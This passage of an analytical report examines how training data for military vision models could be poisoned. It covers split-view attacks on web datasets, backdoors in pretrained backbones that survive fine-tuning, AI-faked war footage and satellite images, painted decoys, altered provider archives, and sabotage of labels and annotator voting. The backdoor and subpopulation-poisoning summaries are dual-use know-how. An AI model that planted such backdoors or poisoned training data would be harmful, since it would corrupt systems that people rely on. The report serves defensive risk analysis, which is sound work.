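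Dataset maintainers have since partly closed the split-view gap. Six of the datasets now publish a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each image, and the most popular download tool has an option to check it. LAION (2024), the non-profit behind several of these datasets, computed its hashes in early 2023 in response to the study. It used them again in August 2024 for Re-LAION-5B, a new version of its largest dataset from which it had removed links to suspected child abuse images.

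Three web datasets that appeared after the study's first release had no hashes for verifying their images. Hash checks also reject harmless changes, because websites often resize or re-encode their pictures. In 2023, 2.9 million CC3M images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Requiring exact matches would have discarded about 62% of the available images, which gives developers a strong incentive to skip the check. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order or holding each copy back for review. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but the study does not report a change.

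None of the ten datasets was military. A company training a tank detector is more likely to encounter this problem indirectly, through a pretrained model whose developers downloaded one of these lists.

### What a fine-tuned model inherits

Many detectors have two main parts. A backbone turns the image into a set of features, such as edges, textures and shapes, and a head turns those features into boxes and class names. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition*, describe the finished model as a composite function, which for an image x can be written:

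output = g(f(x))

Here f is the backbone, which its makers trained on a large general collection, and g is the head, which the later developer trains for a particular task. If f has a backdoor that makes it output features typical of a truck whenever a certain pattern appears, the head receives those features and may report a truck.

Fine-tuning a pretrained model on images that do not contain the trigger can weaken a backdoor only as a side effect of other changes. The developer adjusts the model to reduce its loss on the new images, and the backdoor does not affect that loss. If the developer freezes the backbone, meaning that its parameters stay fixed, the backbone's response to the trigger cannot change.

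Gu and colleagues showed in 2017 that a retrained network can inherit a backdoor from the original. They planted a backdoor in a network for US traffic signs, retrained only its final layers to recognise Swedish signs, and found that the new network also malfunctioned when the trigger appeared. Retraining every layer was long thought to be an effective remedy, and the 2020 survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* concluded that it virtually eliminates an embedded backdoor.

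Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning depends on how the attacker made it. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) compares three kinds in a model for German traffic signs that the researchers fine-tuned on a much smaller set of Belgian ones. A backdoor learned from poisoned images faded slowly. One written directly into the parameters disappeared after a single pass through the new data. The third, built into the network's architecture, remained because fine-tuning changes a model's parameters but not its architecture. Only someone who supplies the model could plant this third kind.

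The models for German and Belgian signs were classifiers, whereas *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022) tested an object detector with a backdoor that made it miss objects. The detector was trained on one public dataset and retrained on another, and it kept the backdoor "to a large extent". This favoured the attacker, because the model performed the same kind of task before and after retraining.

Liu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor can carry over from a classifier to a detector, a harder and more realistic case because developers commonly build detectors on backbones trained for classification. An ordinary trigger tends to lose its effect because the classifier has learned to associate the wrong answer with the trigger and its background together, whereas a detector judges separate regions of the image. A trigger designed to survive the transfer did work, and made the detector report objects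 that were not there. Liu and colleagues consider both an attacker who poisons a small part of the pretraining images and one who publishes an altered model.

The most recent result weakens the case for full retraining as a remedy. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier methods of hiding a dormant backdoor in a pretrained model often succeeded only 1% to 3% of the time after the victim fine-tuned every layer. Its own method, designed to survive such fine-tuning, succeeded up to 97% of the time and also worked on aerial scenes. The tests covered image classification, so they do not show that a vehicle detector would inherit the backdoor as reliably.

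The attacker in that study must train a model, persuade the victim to adopt it, and know the victim's task well enough to gather similar images, which takes more than the ability to post pictures. A model that recognises a few types of armoured vehicle for one kind of drone would be harder to anticipate than a general one. An attacker who publishes a popular model also cannot easily choose who builds on it, and may harm friendly forces.

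Retraining fewer layers can remove more of a backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes attempts to repair detectors already known to be poisoned. For YOLOv5, an earlier relative of the detector Abedin and colleagues used, the repair worked substantially better when the researchers left the backbone unchanged.

The risk to the Ukrainian firms that CSIS describes depends partly on which public models they start from and how many layers they retrain, and both are unknown. Small datasets give them a reason to retrain fewer layers, because a large model retrained on few images can memorise them. If the firms freeze most of the backbone, they will also preserve more of what the public model had already learned, including any effects of poisoning.

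### Altered footage made for propaganda

False images can enter a training set even if nobody intends to poison it. In September 2026 the Institute for the Study of War reported that Russian sources had begun posting AI-altered videos of soldiers raising flags in Ukrainian settlements that Russia had not captured. It counted at least 35 suspected cases between 1 June and 30 August: eight in June, 13 in July and 14 in August. Commercial detection software flagged at least ten as altered with high confidence. The institute thinks the true number is higher, because the software sometimes misses alterations that a trained observer can see.

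Many of the faults were visible. In a video from the Kharkiv region, a soldier had improbable proportions and suddenly vanished. In another, a flag seemed to melt into a roof. Shadows near the soldiers were often inconsistent. The makers used cuts, zooms and camera movements to keep the figures on screen only briefly.

Geolocation, the usual way of checking such footage, was no help. Analysts compare a video's buildings, roads and trees with maps and satellite pictures to establish where it was filmed. In these videos the settlement was often real and the makers had added only the soldiers and flags, so the location was correct although the event had not happened. Some of the bloggers supplied maps to help viewers confirm the place.

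The institute attributes the videos to several military bloggers and a minority of Russian units, not to a centralised programme. The videos featured at least ten regiments and brigades. Their main purpose was to make Russian advances look faster than they were. Russia's defence ministry and the state news agency TASS also circulated some of the footage. One Russian source claimed that a commander had dismissed two subordinates after their unit published an altered video. The institute does not suggest that anyone wanted to corrupt a training set.

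If a developer collected the videos anyway, sampling one frame per second from 35 videos, each assumed to last 30 seconds, would yield about 1,050 frames. That is 0.02% of the ministry's five million, but it would make up almost 4% of a collection the size of Abedin and colleagues'. The share showing the false soldiers would be smaller, because they are visible for only part of each video and a developer would normally remove near-identical frames.

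Generated video would probably do little damage to a model that only detects people. An annotator would label the generated figure "soldier", and the model would learn from some soldiers with the wrong size and shadows. It might also come to associate the marks left by a video generator with soldiers, which would resemble an unplanned backdoor. However, a drone's camera would not normally record such marks in the field, so they would rarely affect the model's output.

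A model that estimates who controls a village would be at greater risk. If its developers took their labels from the posts, every altered video would train it to identify Russian control where there was none. These errors would all favour Russia, which would normally be a reason to suspect a targeted poisoning attack. But an investigator who found false images, a hostile source and a clear beneficiary could still be wrong to conclude that anyone had attacked the model.

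Checking sources would catch only some of this footage. Several of the videos came from established bloggers and official channels, which a test of an account's age and history would not flag. Excluding all Russian sources would be more effective, but it would also remove genuine pictures of Russian equipment, which developers of vehicle detectors need most.

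## Commercial satellite imagery

The first premise, that outsiders can influence training images, is harder to satisfy when a military buys its images directly from a satellite operator. Very few people can add images to an operator's archive, while almost anyone can post a video on Telegram. An adversary could still interfere with the scene on the ground, the operator's archive, the copies that circulate after release, or the labels.

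### From the satellite to the customer

A satellite sends its measurements to a ground station, and the operator processes them into an image. *xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) lists the typical steps. Orthorectification removes distortion from terrain and viewing angle, so that each pixel lies in its proper place on a map. Pan-sharpening merges a detailed black-and-white image with a coarser colour one, and atmospheric correction reduces the effect of haze. These legitimate steps change nearly every pixel, so a customer who receives only the finished image may be unable to tell whether anyone made other changes.

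The operator keeps the picture in an archive and sells licences to use it, directly or through resellers. According to *National Security Space* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) is the main buyer of commercial images for the US armed forces and intelligence agencies. Under a $4 billion contract dating from the 2022 fiscal year, it buys from Vantor (formerly Maxar), Planet Labs and BlackSky. The NRO passes the images to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which stores them and gives military users access.

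The list of suppliers is growing. On 4 May, the NRO (2026) announced awards to EarthDaily, ICEYE and Pixxel. Two of the three are foreign startups, one Canadian and one Indian, according to Breaking Defense's *NRO awards three new contracts for commercial satellite data* (2026). Each new supplier has its own archive and staff, which the government has to trust.

The US Space Force also buys through a private platform, the Global Data Marketplace, which had 319 vendors in July 2026. The contractor that runs it screens vendors for national security concerns, though GAO did not examine that screening in depth. The Space Force's main buying office spent $76.8 million on the platform between January 2023 and September 2025, but only about $70,000 on imagery. It spent $3.1 million on analytic reports, typically PDF files that combine a satellite picture with commentary. For the cheapest reports,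 vendors use "existing or free imagery" instead of ordering new pictures. A false picture in such a report could mislead a planner, but a PDF would make poor training material.

The government also buys the output of vendors' models. The NGA's Luno contracts for commercial analysis are worth nearly $500 million over five years, according to Space4Peace's *Vantor wins intelligence agency contract to monitor space objects*. Under one of them, Vantor turns raw images of objects in orbit into automated detections, classifications and alerts. GAO describes another vendor's algorithm, which the NGA tested for finding illicit airstrips by looking for cleared trees. In such cases the vendor probably chose the training images, and an adversary who influenced those images would not need access to anything the NGA holds.

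Licences create a smaller problem. One Space Force official told GAO about reluctance to train an AI agent on commercial space data, for fear of losing access when the contract ended. Officials at the buying office replied that agencies keep the data they have already bought. If a developer did lose access, an investigator could no longer inspect the images used to train a faulty model.

### Public datasets built from commercial images

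Public datasets show most clearly how archive pictures become labelled training images. For xView, Lam and colleagues used pictures from the WorldView-3 satellite, in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground. They labelled about a million objects in 60 classes across more than 1,400 square kilometres. About 280,000 of these objects are vehicles, according to *cofga* (2021), which introduced a later dataset of aerial images.

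The Pentagon's innovation unit and the NGA assembled the xView dataset to encourage new tools for national security and disaster response, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022). *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) still used it as a benchmark. Military use is therefore plausible, but neither paper identifies a fielded military model trained on xView.

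The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, released a second large set in 2017. *Functional Map of the World* (Christie, Fendley and colleagues, 2017) describes 1,047,691 images from 207 countries and territories in 63 categories, such as construction sites and wind farms. The categories do not include vehicles, so the set suits models that recognise facilities. SpaceNet is narrower still. In 2018 Lam and colleagues described it as outlines of about five million buildings in five locations, with roads recently added. A developer of a vehicle detector might still start from a model trained on either set, and Christie and colleagues published pretrained models with their data.

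Christie and colleagues searched the archive of DigitalGlobe, a predecessor of Vantor, for pictures of chosen locations. They cut these into smaller images and discarded about 30% of the candidates as too cloudy. Outsiders could not add pictures at this stage. The finished images went into public storage run by Amazon, according to *Satellite Image Classification with Deep Learning* (2020). Hosting the images there is safer than distributing lists of web addresses, the method Carlini and colleagues studied, because an attacker cannot replace an image by buying an expired domain. A developer who downloads someone else's copy of the dataset loses this protection.

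### The scene on the ground

Anyone who controls a site can change what a satellite photographs there without access to the satellite or its operator. Russia has done this with decoy aircraft at many air bases. Payne (2023) reported bomber silhouettes on the tarmac at Engels in *Tu-95 Decoys Are Being Painted On Russian Air Base's Apron*. In *Russia adds decoys to air bases near Ukraine*, Africk found imitation bombers at Engels and Dyagilevo, which Ukrainian drones had already attacked, and more decoys at bases in Crimea and southern Russia. The UK Ministry of Defence has identified painted fighters at Kirovskoe in occupied Crimea and similar decoys at at least a dozen other bases, according to Euromaidan Press' *UK intel*.

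A satellite picture of a base with decoy aircraft is authentic. The camera recorded what was there, and a digital signature on the file would be valid, but anyone who concludes that the picture shows real aircraft is mistaken.

The effect of a painted decoy on a model depends on how the annotator labels it. If the annotator recognises the paint and leaves it unlabelled or gives it its own class, the image helps the model tell decoys from aircraft. If the annotator labels it "bomber", the model learns that a flat shape can be a bomber and may report more decoys as aircraft, as the decoys' owner intends. The model would probably still find real bombers, because their labels remain correct. Painted decoys are therefore a poor way to hide an aircraft from a model, though they could plausibly lead its users to waste attention or weapons on false targets.

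Shadows are one way to recognise paint. Christie and colleagues suggest that a model could estimate the height of an object from its shadow and the sun's position, which their dataset records for each image. On flat ground the relation is:

shadow length = h / tan(e)

Here h is the object's height and e is the sun's angle above the horizon. With the sun at 40 degrees, a tail 12 metres high casts a shadow about 14 metres long. That is 48 pixels at xView's resolution but fewer than five in an image with three-metre pixels. Paint casts no shadow. Somebody could paint one, but it would be right only when the sun was in the matching position.

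Africk considers the decoys easy to spot in high-resolution images. They are probably meant to fool attack drones that recognise aircraft shapes through a basic camera, so any effect on training data would be incidental. Images from other days can also reveal the decoys. Britain's defence ministry said in April 2024 that Russian helicopters regularly land on the silhouettes, and The Aviationist's *Russian Helicopters Land On Painted Decoy Fighter Silhouettes Undermining Deception Attempt* (2024) points to a Ka-52 in a satellite image of Kirovskoe.

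A decoy that does fool the annotators can enter a dataset many times. One of the NRO's three main suppliers can photograph the whole world every day, so a silhouette that stays on the tarmac for a year could appear in hundreds of pictures. If a developer split these pictures at random between the training and test sets, the model would score higher for repeating the annotators' mistake. Putting all pictures of one place in the same set avoids this.

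A decoy put in the place of a destroyed aircraft could corrupt the training of a model that assesses damage. After Ukraine attacked Russia's bomber bases on 1 June 2025, sources told the outlet RBC-Ukraine that Russia was placing decoys where burnt aircraft had stood. *Russia hides airfield losses with fake aircraft* cites images of one airfield that show a burnt-out Tu-95 on 2 June and an apparently intact one in the same position on 4 June, with the scorched surface still visible beneath it. An annotator who saw only the second image might have labelled the bomber "undamaged". The sources had an interest in emphasising Russian losses, but anyone with both images can check the comparison.

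Radar can also expose painted decoys. A synthetic aperture radar satellite sends microwave pulses and builds an image from the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. A metal aircraft reflects these pulses very differently from painted concrete. On 5 August 2026 the NRO (2026) announced radar contracts with Capella Space, ICEYE US and Umbra Lab, which should make such checks easier for US analysts. A three-dimensional decoy with metal surfaces might still pass both tests. Radar images are hard for people to read, and if annotators take their labels from an optical image of the same place, a decoy mislabelled in the optical dataset could be mislabelled in the radar dataset too.

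### The provider's archive

An altered image in a provider's archive reaches every customer who later orders it. Outsiders would have to break into the archive to alter an image, but the provider and its government already have access.

On 17 August 2026 the Finnish broadcaster Yle reported that Yandex, a Russian technology company, had hidden a missile site near St Petersburg on its online maps. Yandex had previously blurred such places, but it covered this one, near Kronstadt, with copied pieces of forest, according to Meduza's *Yandex digitally added forest to maps to hide Russian military sites* (2026). Yandex did not answer Yle's request for comment. Marko Eklund, a military expert, told Yle that the Russian authorities might require the company to hide certain sites.

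The edit was crude. The Insider's *Russian tech giant Yandex puts fake forest over satellite image* describes visible seams and repeated patches of vegetation. Strick (2026), in *OSINT Field Notes #13*, compared the picture with Google Earth and Esri's archive of older satellite images, which showed buildings and paved areas where Yandex showed trees. Strick warns that a less repetitive edit, perhaps by a generative model, could have been harder to spot from the picture alone. Comparing it with other providers' images would have exposed it just as well.

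Someone comparing pictures from different dates could mistake a real change on the ground for an edit. Google, Apple and Microsoft maps show the missile batteries in pictures taken before April 2026 but not in more recent ones because, according to Yle, the mobile launchers had moved. The buildings and paving are better evidence because they stay in place.

Two providers may also hide the same place. When Strick examined a military area in Seoul, the Korean service Naver had covered it with copied forest and Google Earth had blurred it. Only Esri's archive showed the buildings and roads.

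Blurring shows that something is missing from an image. Euromaidan Press' *Russian maps blurred 119 of Russia's own military sites* reports that the blurring revealed where those sites were, and attributes the practice to Ukraine's long-range strikes. In December 2024 a Moscow court ordered Yandex to mask an oil refinery at Ryazan that Ukraine had hit several times. Covering a site with fake forest avoids revealing its location if nobody notices the edit.

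The Yandex edit is unlikely to have affected a foreign military model. Eklund saw no operational sense in it, because Ukrainian and Western forces use their own sources. Hiding a site also tends to remove a training example rather than add a false one. It would add a false one only if a developer labelled images from a list of known locations without checking them, so that a picture of forest was labelled "missile site".

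Buying an image does not guarantee that the seller has left it unaltered, especially where the law of the seller's country requires changes. In 2013, Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, a US research group, reported that an aerial image he had bought of Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands showed trees, fields and invented roads in place of a weapons storage area. The federation's *Widespread Blurring of Satellite Images Reveals Secret Facilities* attributes the alteration to the provider and links it to an old Dutch law that requires companies to obscure military and royal sites.

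Hackers could also alter the images. GAO calls commercial space companies a potential target because their data are valuable for defence, and a Space Force official said attacks on commercial satellite communications companies were already happening. Neither describes an attacker who altered stored images. The NGA's own store offers some protection, since later changes to the operator's archive would not affect copies the agency had already received.

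Security specialists have nevertheless catalogued the threat. MITRE, a US non-profit, hosts an entry from a catalogue of attacks on space systems. *Poison AI/ML Training Data* lists science archives, simulated scenes and test data among the places where poisoning might occur. It covers false labels, clean-label backdoors and corrupted calibration data that later processing relies on. A team on the ground could then train a model on the poisoned data and send it to a spacecraft as a routine update. The entry defines a category of attack and does not record an incident. MITRE's site maps attacks to defences, but does not yet link this one to any digital artifacts.

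### Copies in circulation

Outsiders have the easiest access to copies of satellite pictures. Anyone can save one, alter it and post the result, or generate a new picture that looks like one.

On 30 July 2026 Google Earth introduced a feature that made it very simple to fake satellite images. A user could zoom in on a real place, choose "create image" and describe what should appear there, and Google's Nano Banana 2 model would generate it. NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) reports that NPR staff easily made images of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and of a flooded US Capitol. Henk van Ess, an open-source researcher, asked for scenes including a nuclear plant in Iran and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza, and the tool refused none of them.

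In the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), Matt Korda objected that Gemini image generation in Google Earth had very few safeguards. He placed a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one and challenged readers to tell them apart. Google pointed out that every generated image carried SynthID, a hidden watermark that its other tools can detect. Korda answered that researchers had quickly shown that users could not rely on this check, and that a casual viewer would not bother to run it. Google withdrew the feature on 31 July after people shared screenshots that appeared to violate its policies. It plans to bring the feature back with stricter safeguards, according to *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (Schenck, 2026).

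Korda worried about public panic and confusion. He did not expect fake satellite images on their own to start wars or influence targeting, and he did not discuss training data. But a developer who collected the image of the fake silo and labelled it "missile silo" would have added a fake image to the training data with a label that looked right.

Fakes were circulating before Google's feature existed. DW's *Fact check* (2026) reported in March that manipulated and AI-generated satellite images had become part of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. In one case Strick recounts, the Tehran Times published "before" and "after" pictures that supposedly showed a US radar site in Qatar. DW established that the site was a US naval base in Bahrain, and that the first picture was genuine and the second AI-generated. Other satellite images showed that an Iranian attack really had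 damaged the base. Somebody checking the label "damaged" against news reports would therefore have accepted it, even though the damage in the picture was invented.

Another fake satellite image from that war appeared to show a strike on a decoy aircraft that was only painted. SeeCheck's *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* found that the image was much sharper than real satellite pictures, which usually show some blur or atmospheric distortion. A viewer could have correctly recognized the aircraft as paint and still believed that the picture came from a satellite.

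Buying imagery directly from the operator prevents intermediaries from replacing the file. The customer can specify the place and date and ask for the metadata. In the Functional Map of the World dataset, the metadata include the time, the viewing angle, the sun's position and the ground size of each pixel, which help users check a picture for inconsistencies. A screenshot on social media normally has no such metadata, and whoever downloads it must trust everyone who handled it, even if the first copy came from a satellite. Direct purchase does not protect against painted aircraft or changes by the operator.

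Militaries that buy satellite images under contract have little reason to use reposted ones. Smaller developers may have more reason to, particularly when satellite operators restrict sales. A US company told GAO that in February 2026 it temporarily stopped customers from ordering images of the Middle East, to protect American military interests. Anyone who then turned to social media for images would have been collecting them while the Iranian fakes were spreading.

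### The labels

A customer can buy an authentic image and still label it falsely. Outsiders' influence over labels varies between datasets, and the two large American ones were labeled in quite different ways.

Christie and colleagues began with volunteered map data. OpenStreetMap is one such source, and anyone can edit it, so an outsider could have suggested a false location for a category. Members of an online crowd then marked whether the object appeared in a satellite picture of each place. A trusted group drew boxes around the objects, and a second trusted group graded the boxes. In total, 642 people spent about 2,800 hours on the work, an average of 4.4 hours each, so a typical participant had little influence over the dataset.

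The crowd's check made it harder to add a false example than to lose a true one. The first search found 1,938 suitable wind farm locations in the United States, but few American examples reached the final set. Christie and colleagues think the crowd rejected many because thin towers are hard to see from directly above. An attacker who wanted to make a category rare could exploit the same weakness without adding false examples.

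For xView, Lam and colleagues used trained annotators in a single facility, which kept most of the labelling away from the public, but they sent a set of difficult images to a separate crowdsourcing platform, Tomnod, for correction. Each annotator was responsible for every object of one general category in an image. This helped with consistency, but a dishonest annotator could have mislabelled all the trucks in an image without contradicting a colleague's work on the same category. Annotators also took turns checking each other's work, and supervisors looked for missing or invalid labels.

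Experts then labelled six images from each batch and compared their labels with the annotators'. A batch passed if the annotators had found at least 95% of the experts' objects and at least 75% of the annotators' boxes matched an expert's. As many as a quarter of the boxes in a passing sample could therefore be wrong. That limit would leave room for a small number of deliberate errors, though it may be reasonable for crowded city scenes, where honest people disagree about where one building ends and the next begins.

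## Wrong labels

Wrong labels generally do more harm when they are concentrated on one type of vehicle, because they can train a model to misidentify it. The same number of errors scattered at random partly cancel out. To concentrate them, a saboteur needs access to the labelling and has to get past whoever checks it.

### Who labels military images

The US government's largest labelling project is Sequoia, a contract worth up to $708 million over as many as seven years. It supports several programmes, including NGA Maven, which uses models to find objects in satellite and airborne images, according to NGA (2024). Enabled Intelligence won the contract in September 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025). The company also sells labelled drone video from Ukraine. Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708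 million AI training contract* (2025) lists BAE Systems and Vantor among its partners. Vantor also sells satellite images to the government, so one company may handle both a picture and its label.

Defense Daily's *NGA Releases RFP For $708 Million Data Labeling Effort* says the work relies on manual labelling. The full request for proposals is on a classified website, and the public documents do not state how many people label each image or who checks the labels. Enabled Intelligence specialises in labelling for classified systems, which normally requires a security clearance. An anonymous outsider is therefore unlikely to sabotage the labels, though a vetted insider still could.

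Project Maven, which the NGA took over from the Pentagon in 2022, once relied on much less restricted labour. The Intercept (2019) reported that in October 2017 Google, then a contractor on the project, sent raw images and labelling instructions to CrowdFlower (later renamed Figure Eight), a company that splits work into small tasks for people who sign up online. The images came from wide-area motion imagery, which is continuous footage of a large area, and Google used the workers' labels to train its software to tell buildings, trees and other objects apart. A Figure Eight account executive confirmed that the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military.

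Figure Eight had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia, as well as the United States. The Intercept does not report where the people who labelled the Maven images lived, or that anyone sabotaged the work. Secrecy offered some protection, because workers who do not know a task's purpose have little reason to sabotage it. A hostile intelligence service with accounts on the platform might still have guessed what the overhead images were for.

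Later reporting on outsourced defence work mostly concerns language. The Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), an investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, found that the Australian company Appen held US military contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020 for linguistic projects, including a database of Somali telephone conversations. Appen did not tell its gig workers the full purpose of their tasks. GIJN's *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South* reports a case closer to image recognition, in which workers in East Africa and South Asia drew boxes around people in CCTV footage without knowing the work was for Russian surveillance systems.

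Trained analysts make mistakes too. For *cofga*, two teams of aerial imagery analysts marked vehicles as small or large, and experts then checked their work. About 4.5% of the labels gave the wrong size, 4.3% of the detections were false, and the analysts had missed about 6.2% of the vehicles.

Software often does part of the labelling. Video annotators may label every tenth frame by hand and let a tracking program draw the boxes in the frames between. Koksal, Ince and Alatan (2020), in *Effect of Annotation Errors on Drone Detection with YOLOv3*, found many misplaced boxes in a public set of thermal drone videos, possibly because its makers had labelled it this way. Human reviewers preferred automatically corrected boxes to the originals in 66 of 100 videos.

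A model can also propose a class for a person to confirm. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2026) compared annotators' answers with and without such a proposal. Annotators leaned towards the proposed class in a set of everyday photographs, but hardly or not at all in KITTI, a set of street scenes. The bias depended partly on how ambiguous the objects were, so a wrong proposal would probably do more harm when annotators are telling apart two similar types of tank than when they are telling a tank from a car.

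### How a wrong label moves the boundary

Suppose a classifier tells tanks from trucks by length alone. Its training set contains four tanks that are 6, 7, 7 and 8 metres long and four trucks that are 9, 10, 10 and 11 metres long. The classifier averages the lengths under each label and puts its boundary halfway between the two averages.

| Labels | Average "tank" | Average "truck" | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
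| All correct | 7.00 m | 10.00 m | 8.50 m |
| The 8 m tank labelled "truck" and the 9 m truck labelled "tank" | 7.25 m | 9.75 m | 8.50 m |
| The 8 m tank and one 7 m tank labelled "truck" | 6.50 m | 9.17 m | 7.83 m |

Two of the eight labels are wrong in each of the lower rows. The boundary does not move when one tank is labelled a truck and one truck is labelled a tank, but when two tanks are labelled trucks, it drops by 67 centimetres and the model classifies an 8-metre tank as a truck.

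A neural network uses far more than one measurement, but a similar rule applies. Let p be the true probability that a vehicle with a certain appearance is a tank, α the share of tanks that annotators label "truck", and β the share of trucks that they label "tank". The label "tank" then accompanies that appearance with probability

q = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β

A model that has learned these frequencies answers "tank" when q is above one half, which means when

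p > (½ − β) / (1 − α − β)

If the two error rates are equal and below 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.5, the same as with perfect labels. If annotators mislabel 20% of the tanks and none of the trucks, it rises to 0.625. The model will still recognise a tank in a clear picture, where p is close to 1, but may miss a tank half hidden by trees.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) that certain networks can tolerate random labeling errors if the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. This limit applies when the wrong labels are spread evenly across all the other classes. With ten classes, it is 90%. It drops to 50% if every wrong label for a class names the same other class. The proof assumes unlimited training images, so a developer with a few hundred pictures of a rare vehicle has much less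 protection.

### What random errors cost a detector

Researchers measure the damage by adding a known share of errors to a good dataset, training a detector on it and testing the detector on correct labels. Ryoo, Jo and colleagues (2023) did this in *Universal Noise Annotation* with COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. Their detector's average precision was 37.4 out of 100 with the original labels.

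| Error added to the training labels | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | 36.5 | 36.0 | 35.0 |
| Shifted box | 37.0 | 36.6 | 35.4 |
| Missing box | 37.1 | 36.8 | 36.1 |
| Invented box | 37.1 | 36.9 | 36.5 |
| All four, each at this rate | 35.7 | 33.1 | 26.6 |

At 20%, the four errors together caused a loss of 10.8 points, although their separate losses add up to only 6.6. *Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets* (2022) likewise found wrong classes the most harmful on COCO, but invented boxes did more damage there than missing ones. On KITTI, *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data* (2019) reports that removing half of the boxes lowered a detector's score from 0.629 to 0.518, while corrupting the classes in half of the images lowered it to 0.385.

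Objects in overhead images are often tiny, which makes the position of the box more important. In *Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a dataset whose average object is 12.7 pixels across. Missing or invented boxes lowered the detector's score by less than two points even at a rate of 60%, though the score was only about 16 to begin with. Shifting and resizing every box by random amounts of up to 30% cut the score nearly in half. For an average object, 30% is about four pixels, enough to fill much of the box with bare ground.

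Ordinary tracking errors are probably much less harmful. Koksal and colleagues measured box shifts in the thermal videos and found a standard deviation of just under 6% of the box's size, about what random shifts of up to 10% would produce. With shifts of up to 10%, the two standard detectors that Zhu and colleagues tested lost one point or less on a more lenient score.

Random class errors also harm some classes more than others. When Zhu and colleagues gave 40% of the objects a wrong class, one detector's score for vehicles fell only from 24.5 to 24.2, but its score for swimming pools fell from 4.7 to zero. In military data, the comparable class would be a rare launcher or radar with few correct examples to outweigh the errors.

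Kröber, Hoxha and Roscher (2026), in *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing*, studied classifiers that give one label to a whole overhead scene. Mislabelling 10% of the training images lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points in the mildest case, where the errors were spread evenly across all classes, and by 5.5 points in the worst, where they were concentrated in a few pairs of classes. The two cases also used different datasets, so the concentration of errors does not explain the whole gap.

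Most labelling mistakes by honest annotators are omissions. When Penquitt and colleagues relabelled KITTI, they found missing boxes equal to 57.4% of the original number of labels, and wrong classes equal to 2.6%. Many of the missing objects were small or lay in areas that the original annotators were allowed to ignore. Among larger and clearer objects, the figures were 2.4% and 1.2%. A saboteur who leaves vehicles unlabelled would therefore have more honest errors to hide among than one who swaps classes, at least where the vehicles are small. Random omissions do little harm, but omitting every vehicle of one type would push the model towards treating that type as background.

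### Errors aimed at one group

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) tested how few wrong labels could spoil a classifier's answers for one group of similar images. They sorted small photographs of ten kinds of object into groups, using features extracted by a trained network, and added images from a chosen group to the training set under a wrong label. Adding 126 such images, equal to about 0.5% of the original 25,000, caused a 74% error rate in one group, while accuracy on everything else stayed about the same.

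That group was unusually vulnerable. In tests of a small network with 100 groups, the error rate rose by about 30 percentage points on average across the ten worst-hit groups. An attacker targeting one particular vehicle cannot choose which group it belongs to.

Concentrating the wrong labels on similar images works because they only need to outnumber the correct labels on those images. Suppose a training set has 1,000 pictures of tanks, 100 of them labelled "truck". If the errors are spread evenly, correct labels outnumber them nine to one from every angle. If all 100 are among the 120 pictures taken from behind, 83% of those pictures have the wrong label, and the model will probably learn that the back of a tank is a truck. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) found the same pattern in simpler models. False labels cut accuracy on one small group to 2.8%, but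 were less effective on larger groups.

These experiments used classifiers and no military images, but they make it plausible that enough altered material survives to change the model, which is the third premise, in attacks without a trigger. About a hundred wrong labels might be enough if they all concern the same narrow group.

Testers would notice the fault only if they scored that group separately. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) evaluated publicly available models on new military images, and merged tanks, trucks, cars and buses into a single "vehicle" class so that it could include models trained on civilian data. That was reasonable for the comparison, but a model that labelled every tank a car would have scored no lower as a result.

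### Checks on the annotators

The simplest safeguard is to have several people label each image and accept the majority's answer. Suppose that 10% of annotators are dishonest and work together, that software assigns the images at random, and that honest annotators are always right. The dishonest annotators then form the majority on 2.8% of images with three annotators each, and on about 0.03% with eleven, the minimum that Penquitt and colleagues used. If 40% are dishonest, the figures are 35% and 25%. If more than half are dishonest, adding annotators to each image gives the attacker the majority on more images.

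On an open platform, one person may be able to register many accounts, so the share of dishonest accounts can be much larger than the share of dishonest people. A cleared contractor can prevent duplicate accounts, but one insider in a team of five is 20% of the team. Voting also cannot correct a mistake in the written instructions, because every honest annotator will follow them, so whoever writes the instructions has more influence than any annotator.

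Some systems estimate each worker's reliability and give the more reliable ones more weight. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) shows that malicious workers can defeat such methods by submitting values calculated to cause the greatest error on chosen items. The study covers numerical answers, so it applies more directly to a bounding box's coordinates than to its class label. A saboteur might also earn a high weight by answering easy items honestly.

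Agreement scores measure how often annotators give the same answer, after allowing for chance. Cohen's kappa, a common one, is:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

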